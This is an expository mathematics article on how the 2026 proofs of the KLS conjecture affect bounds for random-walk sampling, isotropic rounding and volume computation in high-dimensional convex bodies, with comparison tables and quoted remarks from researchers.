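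| Bound on ψ_n | Steps of the ball walk from a warm start | ψ_n² for n = 1,000,000, constants set to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| √n (1995) | n³ | 1,000,000 |
| n^(1/4) (Lee and Vempala) | n^2.5 | 1,000 |
| √(log n) (Klartag, 2023) | n² log n | 13.8 |
| (log n)^(1/4) (Letwin, July 2026) | n² √(log n) | 3.7 |
| Universal constant (October 2026) | n² | 1 |

The October proofs added the step from the fourth row to the last. Published running times usually omit powers of log n, and in that notation the last three rows are the same.

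A related algorithm, hit-and-run, shows the gain more clearly because its bound has no hidden factors of log n. It picks a random direction and moves to a uniformly random point on the chord of K through x in that direction, so there is no step size to choose. Ruizhe Zhang (2026), in *Hit-and-Run Mixes as Fast as the Ball Walk*, proved in August that it needs at most

C · n² · ψ_n² · (log(M/ε))³

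steps in an isotropic body. With *The KLS constant is O(log^(1/4) n)*, this was n²√(log n) times the last factor, and the KLS theorem removes the √(log n).

Most of the progress on this algorithm came from improving the dependence on M/ε, not from better bounds on ψ_n. The previous bound, by Chen and Eldan, had the same factor n²ψ_n² but grew like the 11th power of M/ε, whereas Zhang's grows like the cube of its logarithm. For M = 2 and ε = 0.01, the 11th power is about 2 × 10^25 and the cube of the logarithm is about 150. Zhang's bound depends on ψ_n because the proof cuts K into line segments and uses the Poincaré inequality to estimate how spread out the mass is along a typical one.

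### Rounding a body

These mixing times assume a body in isotropic position, but the input may be long and thin. If K contains the unit ball and its largest variance is κ, the ball walk needs about n²κ steps, and κ can be very large. An algorithm therefore has to round the body first by finding an affine map that makes it nearly isotropic. This is circular because finding the map requires the covariance matrix, and estimating that matrix requires samples.

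Jia and colleagues avoided this circularity by working outwards. They intersect K with a ball around a known interior point, make the intersection isotropic, enlarge the ball and repeat. Each round has several stages and starts with only a few samples, each of which takes many queries. These samples are enough to identify the directions with large variance, and stretching all the others by a factor of two nearly doubles r, the radius of the largest known ball inside the body. The number of samples per stage grows like r² and the number of queries per sample falls like 1/r², so every stage takes about n³ψ_n² queries.

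The remaining factor is the number of rounds. In the 2020 version of the paper, the algorithm doubled the outer ball each round, so it needed only logarithmically many rounds and n³ψ_n² queries in total. Jia and colleagues concluded that a proof of KLS would yield an n³ algorithm for volume. In the revised version, the algorithm enlarges the ball by a factor of only 1 + 1/√n each round, so it needs about √n rounds and, in the form that Ruizhe Zhang gives, n^3.5 · ψ_n² queries. The claim that doubling would also work became a conjecture.

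Liu, Stepin and colleagues disproved it in *Near-Optimal Oracle Bounds for Isotropic Rounding* on 6 October 2026, two days after the first complete proofs of KLS. They found a symmetric convex body whose intersection with an ellipsoid is isotropic, so the intersection's variances add up to n. Doubling the ellipsoid's size raises that sum to at least a constant times n². So for this algorithm, the KLS theorem only lowers the bound from n^3.5 · √(log n) to n^3.5, ignoring the other logarithms.

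The same paper reaches n³ in a different way, by multiplying the uniform density by a Gaussian factor instead of cutting K off with a ball. The Gaussian is narrow at first and becomes wider in each phase. Its variance may grow by a factor of up to about n² from one phase to the next, which is far too much for the ball walk. So Liu and colleagues use a particle that travels in straight lines, reflects off the boundary and changes its velocity at random times. Its relaxation time grows like √C_P, while the ball walk's grows like C_P. A sample therefore takes about n²√κ queries, which for κ = n² is n³ instead of n⁴.

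Each phase ends with about n samples, each taking n² queries. The number of phases is logarithmic, so the total is n³ queries up to logarithmic factors. The proof uses Klartag's 2023 bound on C_P, which has a factor of log n. Replacing that bound with the KLS theorem would remove another power of log n but would not change the exponent of n.

Liu and colleagues also prove that every rounding algorithm needs at least order n³/(log n)² queries. They construct random bodies that have almost the same variance in every direction and whose centre of mass lies about four standard deviations from the origin in an unknown direction. Rounding such a body means locating its centre, which requires information of order n. The answers to q queries provide at most a constant times q(log n)²/n², so q must be at least of order n³/(log n)².

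### Computing the volume

The first polynomial-time volume algorithm, from 1989, needed about n²³ steps, and by 2003 Lovász and Vempala had reduced this to n⁴. They correctly remarked that a proof of KLS might lead to n³, but that problems with achieving isotropic position would remain.

Volume algorithms start from a density with a known integral, move through a sequence of intermediate densities to the uniform density on K, and use samples to estimate the ratio of each pair of neighbouring integrals. Ben Cousins and Santosh Vempala used Gaussians restricted to K. If K contains the unit ball and the mean squared distance of its points from its centre is of order n, their method needs about n³/ε² queries for a relative error of ε. The KLS conjecture mattered only for rounding K beforehand, because the Gaussian factor in their densities gives a Poincaré inequality without it.

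| Bounds used | Queries for rounding and volume, other logarithms omitted |
|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues, with the July 2026 bound | n^3.5 · √(log n) + n³/ε² |
| Jia and colleagues, with the KLS theorem | n^3.5 + n³/ε² |
| Liu and colleagues | n³/ε² |

For an error of 1 per cent, n³/ε² is 10,000n³, and n^3.5 exceeds this only in dimensions above 100 million. In dimension 1,000, the change from the first row to the second would reduce the total by about half a per cent. This comparison is rough because it sets all unspecified constants to 1, but it suggests that rounding seldom accounted for most of the total. The best lower bound for volume computation is of order n², so it may be possible to improve on n³.

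### How much does the last logarithm matter?

In Xinzhi Zhang's announcement, Microsoft describes the proof as removing "a major theoretical obstacle to understanding the efficiency of randomized algorithms". Speaking about Chen's bound in 2021, Sébastien Bubeck, then also at Microsoft Research, told Quanta Magazine that computer science didn't need the full conjecture "to get the full impact".

The formulas mostly support Bubeck. Chen's bound had already lowered the exponent for the ball walk from 2.5 to 2, apart from a term that vanishes as n grows, and later bounds reduced the remaining factor to a power of log n. The last improvement, from July to October 2026, is a factor of √(log n), which is 2.6 in dimension 1,000 and 3.7 in dimension one million. It lowers the number of steps that can be proved to be enough, but doesn't make any walk faster. That matters if the running time is set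 by a theorem, and much less if the user stops when the output looks stable.

Microsoft's description is fair if the emphasis is on "theoretical". The order n² is now exact for the ball walk from a warm start, and the question that led to the conjecture is fully answered.

The explicit constant of Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan may prove more useful than the removal of the logarithmic factor. For an isotropic log-concave measure with smooth potential V, the Langevin diffusion is the continuous random motion dX = −∇V dt + √2 dB. Under a Poincaré inequality with constant C_P, its χ² divergence from the target falls at least as fast as e^(−2t/C_P). With C_P ≤ 25 and a 2-warm start, the total variation distance is below 1 per cent by time 98 in every dimension. Earlier bounds with unspecified constants gave no such number. There is still none for the ball walk, because its analysis contains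 other unspecified constants.

The theorem also does not reduce the extra time that a less warm start requires. If the starting distribution is only e^1000-warm, the same calculation for the diffusion gives a time of 12,600 instead of 98. For the ball walk, Lee and Vempala avoid this slowdown with a log-Sobolev inequality. After cutting off the far parts of the body, they prove a bound of order n^2.5 steps from almost any single starting point, not counting rejected steps. They also show that their analysis is essentially the best possible, whatever the value of ψ_n.

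Other methods have a similar overhead. Kook and Vempala (2024), in *Sampling and Integration of Logconcave Functions by Algorithmic Diffusion*, generate a warm start for an isotropic body in about n³ queries, and Liu and colleagues do so in about n^2.5. In dimension 1,000, ignoring constants and logarithms, the first sample with the n^2.5 method takes about 32 times as many queries as each later one, while KLS reduces the queries for later samples by at most a factor of 2.6.
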